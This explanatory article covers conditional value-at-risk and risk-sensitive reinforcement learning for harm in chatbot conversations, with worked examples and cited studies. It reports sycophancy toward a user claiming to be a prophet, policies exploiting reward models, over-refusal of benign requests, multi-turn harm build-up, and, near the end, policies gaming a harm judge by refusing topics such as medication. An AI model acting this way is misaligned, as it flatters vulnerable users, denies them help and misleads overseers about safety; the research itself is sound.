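# Conditional value-at-risk and risk-sensitive reinforcement learning for harm in conversations

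## Why an average can hide severe conversations

Risk-sensitive reinforcement learning is a group of methods for training a system to account for its worst outcomes as well as its average one. The most common measure is conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), the average outcome within a stated worst share, such as the worst 1%. The methods matter for chatbots because developers usually train an assistant to raise its average score, and the average can rise while a small share of conversations goes badly wrong. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on training language models, describes one such conversation from April 2025, after an update to OpenAI's model GPT-4o, in which a user claimed to feel like both a god and a prophet and the assistant replied with admiration. Lambert attributes this kind of flattery to training data, which can put too much weight on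 being supportive and too little on being accurate. A supportive tone probably does no harm in most conversations, but it could do a lot of harm in that one.

### A conversation as an episode

In reinforcement learning, an agent takes actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its behaviour to get more reward. One complete run is called an episode. The agent's policy is the rule that sets the probability of each possible action in each situation, or state.

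Gao, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Regressing the Relative Future*, fit a conversation into this scheme as follows. The state is the whole transcript so far, ending with the user's latest message. The action is the assistant's next reply, sampled from the policy. The user's answer is the environment's move: it depends on the transcript, it is partly random, and it completes the next state. When the last turn is over, the whole conversation earns a single number, its return, and higher is better. With x for user messages, y for replies and h for the turn:

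- state: s_h = (x₁, y₁, …, x_h)
- action: y_h ~ π(· | s_h), where π is the policy
- user's answer: x_{h+1} ~ T(· | s_h, y_h), where T describes how users respond
- return: R = r(x₁, y₁, …, x_H, y_H), after H turns

Ordinary training maximises the expected value of R. Even under a fixed policy, R has a distribution of values, because different users arrive, the policy samples different replies, and people respond differently to the same reply.

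Conversations are awkward to train on because they need a user. Jiang, Samanta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Iterative Policy Optimization* that a policy cannot produce a conversation by itself, since somebody has to answer every reply. Real users are generally unavailable during training, and faithful simulated users are hard to build. Jiang and colleagues also note that an assistant's success often becomes clear only once the conversation has ended. Harm, too, often becomes clear only then, since each reply may look acceptable while the user drifts towards a bad decision.

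Much practical training therefore uses a simpler episode. In the standard setup that Lambert describes, an episode is one prompt and one completion, and the completion doesn't affect the next prompt. *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues, 2025) treats every token (a word or piece of a word) as an action, but it also rewards only the finished text. The definitions of tail risk below work for any of these units, and the example uses whole conversations.

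### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the usual way to turn human preferences into a return. It has three stages.

Developers begin with supervised fine-tuning: they train a pretrained language model on examples of good answers until it reliably follows instructions. Next they collect comparisons. The model produces two replies to the same prompt, a person picks the better one, and the developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict such choices. Chaudhary and colleagues give the standard assumption behind this step, the Bradley–Terry model, under which the probability that a person prefers reply y₁ to reply y₂ is

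exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))].

A reply that scores one point more than its rival should win about 73% of the time. In the last stage, the policy generates replies to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser makes high-scoring replies more likely. Lambert reports that InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose methods ChatGPT largely followed, used roughly 10,000 examples for the first stage, 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning.

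A reward model only approximates what people want, and a strong optimiser will find the places where the approximation fails. Lambert describes policies that learned to write long, confident answers of no extra use, or to repeat rare tokens that happened to score well. The standard defence is a penalty for moving away from a reference model, normally the model from the first stage. The developers then maximise

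E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Developers estimate it by averaging log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x) over the policy's own replies. If the policy gives a reply twice the probability that the reference model gives it, the log-ratio is 0.69, and with β = 0.1 the KL penalty lowers the reply's reward by 0.069. A larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference. Most RLHF implementations in 2026 still include this penalty, according to Lambert.

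The KL penalty offers little protection against rare harm. Suppose that 1% of the reference model's replies to every prompt are severe, and that training doubles this share to 2% without changing the relative probabilities among the severe replies or among the rest. The KL divergence is then about 0.004, so at β = 0.1 the penalty is only 0.0004 points. Eliminating the severe replies would also incur a small penalty, about 0.001 points. The penalty restrains large shifts in the bulk of the policy's behaviour, but what happens to the worst 1% depends almost entirely on the reward term, which is an average.

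### Value-at-risk, conditional value-at-risk and the tail fraction

Value-at-risk (VaR) is the threshold between the worst fraction α of N returns and the rest, and CVaR is the average of the returns in that worst fraction, called the tail. When the returns are sorted from worst to best, the tail is the first αN entries and VaR is the last of them. With 1,000 conversations and α = 0.01, VaR is the tenth-worst return and CVaR is the mean of the ten worst. At α = 1, the tail is the whole list, so CVaR equals the ordinary mean.

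Acerbi and Tasche (2001), in *Expected Shortfall*, put the difference in terms of a bank's losses. VaR is the minimum loss in the worst cases, and CVaR is the expected loss in those same cases. So VaR is the mildest member of the bad group, and it stays the same however terrible the others become. For a continuous version of the sorted list, let q(p) be the return that a share p of outcomes falls at or below. CVaR is then the average of q(p) over the tail:

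CVaR_α = (1/α) ∫₀^α q(p) dp.

CVaR is also called expected shortfall or average value-at-risk, as *Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management* (2017) explains. Finance texts often describe the worst 1% as a 99% confidence level, but Tamar, Glassner and Mannor (2014), in *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling*, use "confidence level" for an α that means the share of outcomes in the worst tail. Here α always has that second meaning, so a smaller α means a more extreme tail. Sign conventions also vary. Acerbi and Tasche flip the sign so that a larger figure means more risk, whereas a CVaR of returns keeps the direction of the returns, so higher is better.

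### Two assistants

In a hypothetical test, two assistants each have 1,000 conversations. The return for each conversation is its benefit minus a harm score, which measures how bad the conversation was.

- Assistant A has 990 conversations worth +1 and 10 worth −10.
- Assistant B has 990 conversations worth +0.8 and 10 worth −2.

A's mean reward is (990 − 100)/1,000 = 0.89, clearly higher than B's, which is (792 − 20)/1,000 = 0.772. But in the worst 1% of conversations, A averages −10 and B averages −2. If a conversation counts as severe when its harm score passes some threshold, and all ten bad conversations on each side pass it, the two assistants have the same rate of severe conversations. A developer who looked only at the mean and the rate would not see that A's worst conversations are much worse than B's.

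For any α of at least 0.01 the tail contains the ten bad conversations plus some good ones, which gives

- CVaR of A = [0.01 × (−10) + (α − 0.01) × 1] / α = 1 − 0.11/α
- CVaR of B = [0.01 × (−2) + (α − 0.01) × 0.8] / α = 0.8 − 0.028/α

| Tail fraction α | CVaR of A | CVaR of B | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −10.00 | −2.00 | B |
| 0.05 | −1.20 | 0.24 | B |
| 0.10 | −0.10 | 0.52 | B |
| 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.66 | B |
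| 0.41 | 0.73 | 0.73 | tie |
| 1.00 (the mean) | 0.89 | 0.77 | A |

B scores better than A at every tail fraction below 0.41. Each of A's ten bad conversations is 8 points worse than B's, a total deficit of 80 points. Each of A's good conversations is 0.2 points better, so A needs 400 of them to make up the deficit. A and B therefore tie when the tail holds 410 of the 1,000 conversations, and a smaller tail has too few good ones to offset the bad ones. Over the full list, A's 990 good conversations give it an advantage of 198 points, more than twice the deficit.

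VaR would have missed A's ten disasters. At α = 0.05 it is the fiftieth-worst return, which is +1 for A and +0.8 for B, so A looks better. Many papers define CVaR as the mean of all outcomes at or below VaR, but this can give the wrong answer when outcomes are tied. Tamar and colleagues use this definition under the explicit assumption that outcomes are continuous. All of A's conversations have returns at or below +1, so at α = 0.05 the definition gives the overall mean, 0.89, instead of the correct −1.2. Acerbi and Tasche identified this problem and avoid it by averaging exactly the worst fraction α of the sorted outcomes. Ties will be rare with a reward model that has finely graded outputs, but very common with a rubric that scores conversations from 1 to 5.

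### How good conversations offset bad ones

An average combines the scores of all conversations, so a small improvement across many of them can cancel a large harm in a few. A limit on average harm has the same weakness. In Safe RLHF, developers train with a separate harm score and require its mean to stay below a ceiling. Chaudhary and colleagues object that the scores of good outputs can still offset those of bad ones, and Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) make the same objection in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) also notes that a ceiling on the expected harm score guarantees nothing about the tail. For example, a harm score of 10 in 1% of conversations and 0 in the rest has a mean of 0.1, and so does a harm score of 0.1 in every conversation, so any ceiling on the mean either allows both or rules out both.

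A reasonable alternative is to keep the mean and fix the scores. If ten conversations at −10 are worse than the mean makes them look, −10 was too mild. Multiplying the bad returns of both assistants by 2.5 puts B ahead on the mean, 0.742 to 0.740. But this approach requires a developer to know how much ordinary helpfulness would offset a severe harm, and to accept that gains to some users can compensate for injury to others. Both conditions are demanding. Nobody has a settled figure for how many slightly better recipes would offset one encouraged delusion, and the people who get the recipes are mostly not the people who come to harm. CVaR with a small α limits how far gains in ordinary conversations can offset losses in the tail, but it still depends on the scores within the tail, and choosing α requires another judgement.

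CVaR came from finance, where Acerbi and Tasche were among those who promoted it over VaR, the measure nearly all banks used. Reinforcement learning researchers also took it up, and in 2014 Tamar and colleagues used it to train a program to play Tetris. *Provably Efficient Iterated CVaR Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation and Human Feedback* (2023) combined a form of CVaR with human feedback in theoretical work. In a NeurIPS 2024 paper, Chaudhary and colleagues brought CVaR to the fine-tuning of language models.

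### The decisions, in order

Anyone who wants to apply a tail objective to conversations, or to check somebody else's work, has to settle the following:

1. What counts as one outcome. Ten severe conversations with one user and one severe conversation with each of ten users look identical in the example above, and a developer may want to treat them very differently.
2. How to score harm. The comparison of A and B at small α rests entirely on the numbers −10 and −2, so an unreliable scorer makes the whole exercise unreliable.
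3. Which risk measure and which tail fraction to use. At α = 0.5 Assistant A is the better one again.
4. How to handle many turns: whether to apply the risk measure once to the return of the whole conversation or again at every step.
5. How many conversations to collect, and how. If one of A's bad conversations had been a good one, the mean would move by 0.011 and the worst-1% average by 1.1, a hundred times as much.
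6. How to train on the tail, when most of the sampled conversations lie outside it.
7. What evidence to accept that the tail improved, including who or what scores the final test, since a policy can learn to satisfy the scorer from its own training.

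## Deciding what counts as one outcome: a turn, a conversation or a user

"The worst 1%" is undefined until a developer decides what to count and in which population. Assistants A and B had 1,000 conversations each, and each conversation counted once. If we had counted replies instead, a conversation with fifty replies would have counted fifty times, and if we had counted users, someone who came back every day would have counted the same as someone who came once.

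The unit can change a figure several times over. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated how often signs of distress appear in ChatGPT traffic, both by user and by message:

| Possible sign | Users active in a given week | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

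The shares of users are three to seven times the shares of messages. The two figures in the suicide row aren't fully comparable, because the message figure includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts and the user figure doesn't. If a developer sets α = 0.001, people with signs of suicidal planning could make up all of the worst 0.1% of users, but messages with such signs could make up at most half of the worst 0.1% of messages. OpenAI gave no figures by conversation, the unit that most training would use.

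These are rough estimates. OpenAI warns that with events this rare, small differences in measurement can change the result considerably, and some users appear in more than one row. Journalists still rely on them. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026), for example, multiplied the 0.15% by 900 million users to get more than 1.35 million people a week. That figure counts people who showed signs of distress, whether or not ChatGPT harmed them.

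### From turns to a conversation score

If a scorer rates one reply at a time, the developer has to combine the ratings into a score for the conversation. Take two conversations of 20 turns. In one, a single reply has a harm of 10 and the other 19 have none. In the other, every reply has a harm of 0.6.

| Rule | One reply at 10 | Twenty replies at 0.6 | Worse conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.5 | 0.6 | Twenty mild replies |
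| Sum | 10 | 12 | Twenty mild replies |
| Maximum | 10 | 0.6 | One severe reply |
| Final turn | 0 or 10 | 0.6 | Depends on when the severe reply came |

Each rule also creates its own incentive in training. Under the mean, harmless turns dilute harmful ones. If the conversation with the severe reply went on for another 80 harmless turns, its mean would fall from 0.5 to 0.1, although the user would still have read the same reply. The sum avoids this, but it grows with length, which puts more long conversations in the tail. A policy can then lower its score by ending conversations early, which could cut off the people who most need to talk.

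If a conversation's score is the maximum harm across its replies, adding harmless replies can't lower it, but the score misses a slow build-up of mild harm. It also gives the assistant no credit for repairing harm later in the conversation. Longer conversations still tend to score higher. If each reply independently has a 1% chance of being severely harmful, about 18% of 20-turn conversations will contain at least one such reply.

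Scoring the final state means judging a conversation by its result, such as what the user now believes or plans to do. This is often closest to what people care about, and it rewards an assistant for correcting itself. But transcripts often stop before the outcome is visible, and when a user leaves at turn 12 with dangerous instructions, the final turn may not look alarming.

A discounted sum is another option, common in reinforcement learning, in which each later turn counts for less. Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *UserRL*, compared it with the plain sum when training assistants on multi-turn tasks with simulated users:

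- plain sum: r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T
- discounted sum: r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … + γ^(T−1)r_T, with γ between 0 and 1

They found that the choice of conversation-level score mattered more than how they divided the reward among turns. Their tasks included travel booking and guessing games, so this is only indirect evidence about harm. Discounting suits such tasks because quick progress is good, but it is probably a mistake for harm because it gives less weight to harms that take many turns to develop. With γ = 0.9, a harm of 10 counts in full at turn 1 but as only 1.35 at turn 20.

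For acute harms, such as instructions for self-harm, the maximum score across turns seems the best default, since the user still has the instructions however kind the later turns are. For flattery or growing dependence, a sum or a final-state score fits better. A developer concerned about both can keep two scores and measure the tail of each. Alternatively, a scorer can read the full transcript and give one number, but then the rule for combining turns is hidden in the scorer, and somebody still has to check what it is.

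### How harm builds up over turns

The choice of unit matters because a model that behaves well in one reply may not behave well in a long conversation. Guo, Xu and Ritter (2026), in *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions*, tested this with HarmAmp, a benchmark of 432 malicious and 446 benign scenarios. They took harmful requests from existing tests and kept or rewrote those that met three conditions: the harmful result required substantial help from a model beyond what a web search offers, the result was usable, such as working code or a plan against a specific target, and the work fell naturally into at least three stages.

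The comparison used 132 malicious scenarios held out for testing. In the single-turn version, the assistant received the whole harmful goal in one message. In the multi-turn version, another language model played the user and worked through a plan, basing each message on the assistant's earlier replies. The malicious plans in the benchmark average 4.2 steps. A classifier judged the replies, and a conversation counted as harmful if the assistant produced a harmful completion.

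| Assistant | Harmful, single turn | Harmful, multiple turns |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.85% | 86.36% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.76% | 42.42% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.00% | 14.39% |

Some of this rise must come from having more replies that could be harmful. But if each of four replies independently had Llama's single-turn rate of harm, only about 34% of conversations would contain harm, and at Qwen's rate only about 3% would. Splitting the goal into innocent-looking steps therefore seems to account for most of the rise. The absolute figures are a poor guide to ordinary use, because every simulated user in the comparison was malicious and each conversation was a single session. Guo and colleagues also acknowledge that simulated users can't match the variety of real adversaries.

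They then trained a separate monitor that watches the conversation and advises the assistant. Half of the monitor's reward depended on a harm score for the finished conversation, and the other half rewarded it for intervening sparingly. With the monitor, the share of Llama conversations that were harmful fell from 86.36% to 9.85%. The best ready-made safety classifier reduced it only to 29.55%, even though it could read the full history at every turn. Llama also wrongly refused 55.48% of benign scenarios with that classifier, compared with 11.64% with the monitor.

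Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *EUDAIMONIA*, looked for a milder kind of harm among ordinary users. Their benchmark covers nine behaviours that may encourage unhealthy attachment, including flattery, claims to human experiences, and tactics to prolong the chat. They searched WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations, for cases with a clean first reply and a later violation. They ended up with 229 from 55,207 conversations of two to five turns.

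That is 0.4%, but it isn't an estimate of how often conversations go wrong. The search covered only casual chat, and it cut off each conversation at the first user message that looked like anything else. Only 9.6% of second messages passed this filter, so the researchers judged few conversations beyond the second turn. In addition, a violation in this benchmark is a behaviour that earlier work links to risk, and Huang and colleagues say explicitly that it doesn't demonstrate harm to a user.

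They gave 16 newer models the same real transcripts, up to each user message, and judged the models' replies. Each check paired a conversation with one behaviour, and a model failed if any of its replies showed that behaviour, so the result is a maximum over turns. Grok-4.7 had the lowest failure rate, 20.1%, compared with 13.8% on the benchmark's separate set of opening messages. Claude Opus 4.6's rate rose from 30.8% on the opening messages to 64.7%, mostly because of flattery and overly casual, human-sounding speech, while GPT-4o's fell slightly, from 39.9% to 37.5%. So Opus 4.6 looks better than GPT-4o on first replies but much worse over a conversation. Turn count doesn't explain the whole difference, because the two sets contain different conversations and the earlier replies in the longer ones always came from ChatGPT. Still, someone who chose between these two models on first replies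 could easily choose the wrong one for long chats.

Huang and colleagues also continued 270 conversations for three more exchanges with a simulated user. A given violation appeared in these later replies in 45.9% of cases where the first reply was free of it and 82.4% of cases where the first reply contained it. In the first group, the rate per reply rose from 25.6% at the second turn to 31.5% at the fourth. If replies were independent, even a constant rate of 25.6% would have produced a later violation in about 59% of that group, so violations must cluster in certain conversations. A tail computed over single replies would then count the same bad conversation several times.

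A similar gap appears in tests on suicide and self-harm that Anthropic describes in a post on protecting users' well-being. Claude Opus 4.1 responded appropriately to 97.2% of single messages with clear risk, and Claude Opus 4.5 to 98.6%. In multi-turn scenarios, the figures were 56% and 86%. The difference between the models was therefore 1.4 points on single messages and 30 points in multi-turn scenarios. The two tests use different scenarios and criteria, so length may not explain the whole drop in scores.

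### Pooled and per-context tails

With the conversation as the unit, there are still two ways to form a tail. A pooled tail takes the worst α of all conversations together. A per-context tail takes the worst α of what the policy could produce from each starting context, and then averages over contexts. Liu and colleagues write their training objective in the per-context form, with a prompt as the context. With a harm score H in place of a return, the tail is at the high end and a lower CVaR is better:

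- pooled tail: CVaR_α(H), over all contexts and conversations at once
- per-context tail: E_x[CVaR_α(H | x)], where x is the starting context

Suppose 5% of conversations are crises and the other 95% are ordinary. Under policy P, every crisis conversation has a harm of 5, and each ordinary context has a 10% chance of leading to a conversation with a harm of 1. Under policy Q, every crisis conversation has a harm of 4, and each ordinary context has a 10% chance of leading to a conversation with a harm of 2. The remaining conversations have no harm.

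At α = 0.05 the pooled tail is exactly the crises, so P scores 5 and Q scores 4, and Q is better. In the per-context tail, a crisis contributes 5 or 4 as before, but each ordinary context contributes its own worst 5%, which is 1 for P and 2 for Q:

- P: 0.05 × 5 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.2
- Q: 0.05 × 4 + 0.95 × 2 = 2.1

Now P is better, and by a wide margin.

The pooled tail is useful because it describes actual outcomes, such as how bad the worst 5% of this month's conversations were. It directs effort to the people with the most at stake, and it needs only one conversation per context, which is all a deployed system produces.

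Its weakness is that it depends on the mix of traffic. Suppose crises fall from 5% of traffic to 1%, and neither policy changes. The worst 5% now holds all the crises plus a larger number of ordinary conversations, so P scores 1.8 and Q scores 2.4, which makes P the better policy. The order changes when crises are 2.5% of traffic, so a developer who trains on a prompt set with extra crisis cases may choose a different policy from the one that real traffic would favour. The per-context tail also shifts with the traffic, but P stays ahead, 1.04 to 2.02.

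The per-context tail penalises a policy that usually replies well to a message but occasionally replies terribly. This protects each user against an unlucky draw, and two people who send the same message should get similar care. One serious drawback is that the measure needs many conversations from the same starting point. At α = 0.05, only one of twenty conversations from a context falls in its tail, and a real user can't have the same conversation twenty times.

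The other drawback is that a per-context tail offers little protection against a model that is consistently bad for a small group of people. If a policy always produces the same result in any given context, each context's CVaR is just that result, and averaging over contexts gives the ordinary mean. For example, suppose a policy reliably causes a harm of 10 in 1% of contexts and none in the rest. At α = 0.01, its pooled tail is 10, but its average per-context tail is only 0.1. A policy with a 1% chance of that harm in every context would score 10 on both.

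More generally, the per-context harm cannot exceed the pooled harm at the same α. Taking the worst share α of conversations from every context selects a share α of all conversations, and the pooled tail is the share α with the most harm. A low per-context figure therefore doesn't show that the pooled figure is low.

A sensible compromise is to divide contexts into a few groups in advance, such as crises and ordinary requests, and measure a pooled tail within each. A change in either group is then visible regardless of the traffic mix. Somebody still has to decide openly how much a point of harm in one group matters compared with a point in the other.

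### Distress that users bring and harm that the assistant adds

A pooled tail tends to fill up with conversations from people who were in distress before they typed anything. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), an analysis of real-world chatbot use, reports markers of severe user vulnerability in about one in 300 conversations. At α = 0.001, the tail is the worst one in 1,000 conversations, so there are more than three such conversations for every place in it. A scorer that reacts to distress in the transcript could therefore fill the tail with vulnerable people's conversations, whatever the assistant did.

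OpenAI's 0.15% figure for suicidal planning measures the prevalence of distress, so it includes people whom ChatGPT answered well. Calculating a rate of harm would also require the share of these people for whom the replies made things worse, which OpenAI did not give. OpenAI did estimate that responses falling short of its guidelines had become 65–80% less common in production traffic, but it didn't say how common they were before. It also reported that its updated model complied with the guidelines 91% of the time on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. OpenAI chose those conversations because they were likely to cause failures, so the other 9% can't be used as the failure rate among ordinary users.

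*Who's in Charge?* comes closer to separating the two. It found a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality in 0.076% of conversations, evidence that such distortion had occurred in 0.048%, and evidence of distorted actions in 0.018%. Severe vulnerability was about seven times as common as actual distortion of reality. But distortion was mostly more frequent where amplifying factors such as vulnerability were stronger, so leaving vulnerable users out of the tail would probably also remove many cases of actual distortion.

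Clinical reports also leave the cause unclear. Dolan (2026), in *"AI psychosis" appears rare but real*, describes a study at one large medical centre in which 61% of "AI psychosis" cases involved people in their first episode of psychosis. This is a share of known cases, so it doesn't measure how common such cases are among chatbot users. It also doesn't show whether the chatbot brought on the episode or the person started confiding in it as the episode began. Mills Rodrigo (2026), in *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health*, notes that it is hard to establish a causal link between distress and turning to a chatbot for help, and that some people without earlier conditions also seem to have developed delusions.

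One remedy is to score the change between the start and end of the conversation. A user who starts at 8 on a distress scale and ends at 6 scores −2, while one who starts at 1 and ends at 5 scores +4. Scoring only final distress would make the first conversation look worse.

Subtracting b(x), the harm already present in context x, from the outcome H can change how policies rank on the pooled tail, but not on the mean or the per-context tail. The mean falls by the same amount for every policy, and so does the CVaR within each context. In the pooled tail, the subtraction can change which conversations are among the worst. If the crisis users of policies P and Q arrived with a harm of 3.5, P adds 1.5 in a crisis and Q adds 0.5. The worst 5% of added harm then averages 1.5 for P and 2 for Q, whose tail now consists of ordinary conversations. P therefore has the lower pooled CVaR after the subtraction,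 although Q had the lower one before it.

However, it is difficult to measure how badly off a person is at the start of a conversation. People often reveal how bad things are only after several messages, so an early score is too low and the later disclosure looks like harm the assistant caused. People who arrive at their worst also tend to improve somewhat regardless, which makes the assistant look better than it is. And a person who starts at the top of the scale can't score any worse, even if the conversation harms them.

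Improved mood is a particularly weak sign of safety, because somebody who believes he is a prophet will probably sound happier after an assistant agrees with him. In a separate analysis of conversations in which people sought emotional support or advice, Anthropic found that users' sentiment typically became more positive over the conversation, and took this as a hint that Claude doesn't reinforce negative patterns. That may well be right on average, but users' sentiment probably wouldn't reveal the exceptions.

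A change score can also excuse neglect. If a user in crisis asks for help and gets a cheerful answer about something else, the user may be no worse off than before, and the change is zero. Comparing the assistant's reply with a reference reply to the same transcript handles this better:

added harm = H(x, y) − H(x, y_ref).

The choice of y_ref sets the zero point, so a weak reference makes almost any policy look safe. The cheerful answer scores badly against what a competent counsellor would have written, but it may look acceptable if y_ref comes from last year's model. Guo and colleagues used a rough reference when they selected scenarios for HarmAmp, asking whether the assistant offered more than a web search would.

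Over several turns, the comparison needs a conversation that never took place, because the user would have answered the reference reply differently. After two or three exchanges, the two transcripts have little in common. Researchers can avoid this by holding the history fixed. Huang and colleagues did so by giving every model the same transcripts, but they acknowledge that this doesn't measure how a model's own earlier replies change a conversation's course. In another test, Anthropic had newer Claude models take over real conversations about mental health struggles, suicide or self-harm, some of which older models had handled badly. Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 91% of cases and Opus 4.1 in 36%. This measures how well a model recovers when a conversation has already gone badly, but a model that recovers well might still let its own conversations go badly.

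For training, the fairest of these options is probably to compare the policy's reply with a good reference reply at each point in the transcript, because this holds the policy responsible only for what it could have done differently. For monitoring, the raw scores are still worth keeping, because a user in danger needs attention whatever the cause.

### Mild harm across one user's conversations

Some harm never shows up in any single conversation. OpenAI's definition of emotional reliance, for instance, includes exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of relationships, well-being or obligations. The evidence for such attachment is a pattern over weeks, and each chat might look pleasant on its own.

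Suppose 1,000 users have ten conversations each. Ten users experience a harm of 1 in every conversation, another 100 experience a harm of 3 in just one of their conversations, and all other conversations have a harm of 0. The worst 1% of the 10,000 conversations are the 100 with a harm of 3, so the tail includes none of the ten users who are harmed in every conversation. But if harms add up across conversations, those ten users have a total of 10 each and are the worst 1% of users.

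The boundary of a conversation is also partly arbitrary because it depends on the interface. One person may keep a single chat open for months while another starts a new one every morning, so the same exchanges could count as one outcome or as a hundred. NPR describes a 29-year-old woman who died by suicide in February 2025 and had confided for months in a therapist persona on ChatGPT. Her parents, her best friend and her therapist hadn't known how serious things were. The record of nearly 1,800 pages doesn't establish that the chatbot contributed to her death, but scoring it one day at a time would have missed how her situation developed.

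A per-user tail would need several things that a conversation tail doesn't:

- **A link between conversations.** The developer has to connect one person's chats over time, which raises privacy questions and fails when people use several accounts or none.
- **A time window.** OpenAI's figures are weekly. If the same people showed signs of suicidal planning every week, 0.15% a week would also be 0.15% a year. If they were different people every week, it would be 7.8% of a fixed group of users.
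- **A rule for combining conversations.** The choice between mean, sum, maximum and final state comes back at this level. A sum puts the heaviest users in the tail simply because they talk the most, and a mean hides one disastrous night among a hundred harmless ones.
- **A way to treat people who leave.** A user who stops writing may have recovered, lost interest or come to harm, and the logs look the same in all three cases.

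Training on such a tail is harder still. One episode would last for months, so the developer would need simulated users who remember earlier sessions and whose lives change between sessions. Nobody has shown that simulated users can do this faithfully. HarmAmp covers single sessions only, and Huang and colleagues say that studying attachment and dependence requires following real users over time. There are also far fewer outcomes to learn from. If 1,000 users have 10,000 conversations, the worst 1% contains 100 conversations but only ten users.

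For now, it is more practical to train on conversations and, where the user permits it, include a summary of their earlier chats in the starting context. The scorer can then treat the tenth late-night conversation in a row differently from the first. The developer can still measure the per-user tail on deployed traffic without training on it, and compare it with the per-conversation tail after each update. If the per-conversation tail improves while the per-user tail gets worse, the update has probably left the same users with less harm in each conversation but harm in more of them.

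## Scoring harm so that the tail can be trusted

After choosing a unit, a developer needs a harm score for each outcome. People usually start with grades, such as mild, moderate and severe, and often agree on their order but not on how far apart they are. The distances matter too, because CVaR averages the scores in the tail. Scoring errors also affect CVaR more than they affect an ordinary mean, because the conversations with the worst scores tend to include the scorer's worst mistakes.

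### Why the distances between grades matter

In another example, policies P and Q have 10,000 conversations each and α = 0.01, so the tail is the worst 100. P's tail has 20 severe conversations and 80 mild ones, while all 100 in Q's tail are moderate. Every other conversation has a harm of 0, and a lower CVaR is better.

| Scores for mild, moderate, severe | CVaR of P | CVaR of Q | Better policy |
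|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 1.4 | 2.0 | P |
| 1, 3, 20 | 4.8 | 3.0 | Q |

The conversations are the same in both rows, and so is the order of the grades, but the better policy changes.

VaR would favour P on both scales, because the mildest conversation in the tail is mild under P and moderate under Q. Stretching the scale can't change which conversation occupies a given place in the sorted list. It changes only the number attached to that conversation. For any increasing rescaling g,

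VaR(g(H)) = g(VaR(H)),

so two policies keep their order. The same equation generally fails for CVaR, because the average of rescaled scores isn't the rescaled average. It does hold when g only multiplies every score by a positive constant or adds a constant, so a developer can change the units freely but can't stretch one part of the scale.

VaR's stability isn't much of an advantage here, since P would still have the better VaR if a severe conversation scored a million.

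To see which scales favour which policy, let mild be 1, moderate m and severe s. P has the lower CVaR when 0.8 + 0.2s < m, or equivalently when

s − m < 4(m − 1).

Compared with Q, P has 80 conversations that are one grade better and 20 that are one grade worse, so P is better as long as the step from moderate to severe is less than four times the step from mild to moderate.

Some comparisons come out the same on every scale. With w_j as the score of grade j, and w₀ = 0 for no harm,

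CVaR = Σ_j (w_j − w_{j−1}) × (share of the tail at grade j or worse).

If one policy's share of conversations at each grade or worse is never larger than another's, its CVaR can't be higher, whatever the weights. P and Q don't meet this condition, because P has fewer conversations that are moderate or worse (20 against Q's 100) but more that are severe (20 against none). These counts are worth publishing next to any CVaR figure so that readers can apply their own weights.

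### Setting and testing severity weights

A developer can set the weights by asking people about trade-offs, such as how many moderate conversations would be as bad, in total, as one severe conversation. If the answer is five, and one moderate conversation is as bad as three mild ones, the weights for mild, moderate and severe are 1, 3 and 15. The developer can check this scale by asking directly how many mild conversations would be as bad as one severe one. Someone who answers 50 instead of 15 doesn't yet have a consistent scale, and it is better to find this out before training.

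People will disagree about the weights, even if they are experts. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas et al., 2026) cites evidence that psychiatrists agree poorly when they rate language models' replies, even with a shared and calibrated rubric. A developer can collect the range of defensible weights and recompute the ranking across it. Averaging them into one set of weights and treating it as exact would be a mistake. With mild harm weighted at 1 and moderate harm at 3, the ranking of P and Q reverses when the weight for severe harm reaches 11. If reasonable people put that weight anywhere from 5 to 30, the data can't determine which policy is better, and somebody has to make the value judgement openly.

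The weights also need testing on judgements that the developer didn't use to set them. For example, on the scale 1, 3, 20, seven moderate conversations (21 in total) are slightly worse than one severe conversation (20). If most new raters would much rather prevent the severe one, the scale gives severe harm too little weight relative to moderate harm.

A steeper scale probably matches most people's values better, but it requires a more reliable scorer because errors at the top change CVaR more. On the scale 1, 2, 3, the 20 severe conversations account for 43% of the harm in P's tail, and on 1, 3, 20 they account for 83%. If the scorer mistakes one mild conversation for a severe one, P's CVaR rises by 0.02 on the flatter scale and by 0.19 on the steeper one.

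### False alarms in the tail

Even a fairly accurate scorer can fill the tail with harmless conversations. Suppose 0.1% of conversations are severe, and a judge flags 90% of the severe ones and 1% of the others. In 100,000 conversations:

- 100 are severe, and the judge flags 90 of them.
- 99,900 are not severe, and the judge flags 999 of them.

Only 90 of the 1,089 flagged conversations, about 8%, are severe. Catching every severe conversation would raise that share only to 9%. For half of the flagged conversations to be severe, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.09%.

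This changes what a policy learns. Halving the true rate of severe conversations reduces the number of flags by about 4%, while halving the judge's false-alarm rate reduces it by about 46%. A policy therefore earns much more reward by learning to avoid whatever the judge flags by mistake. This may also be easier to learn, for instance by refusing to discuss medication at all. The measured tail would then improve a lot without users being any safer.

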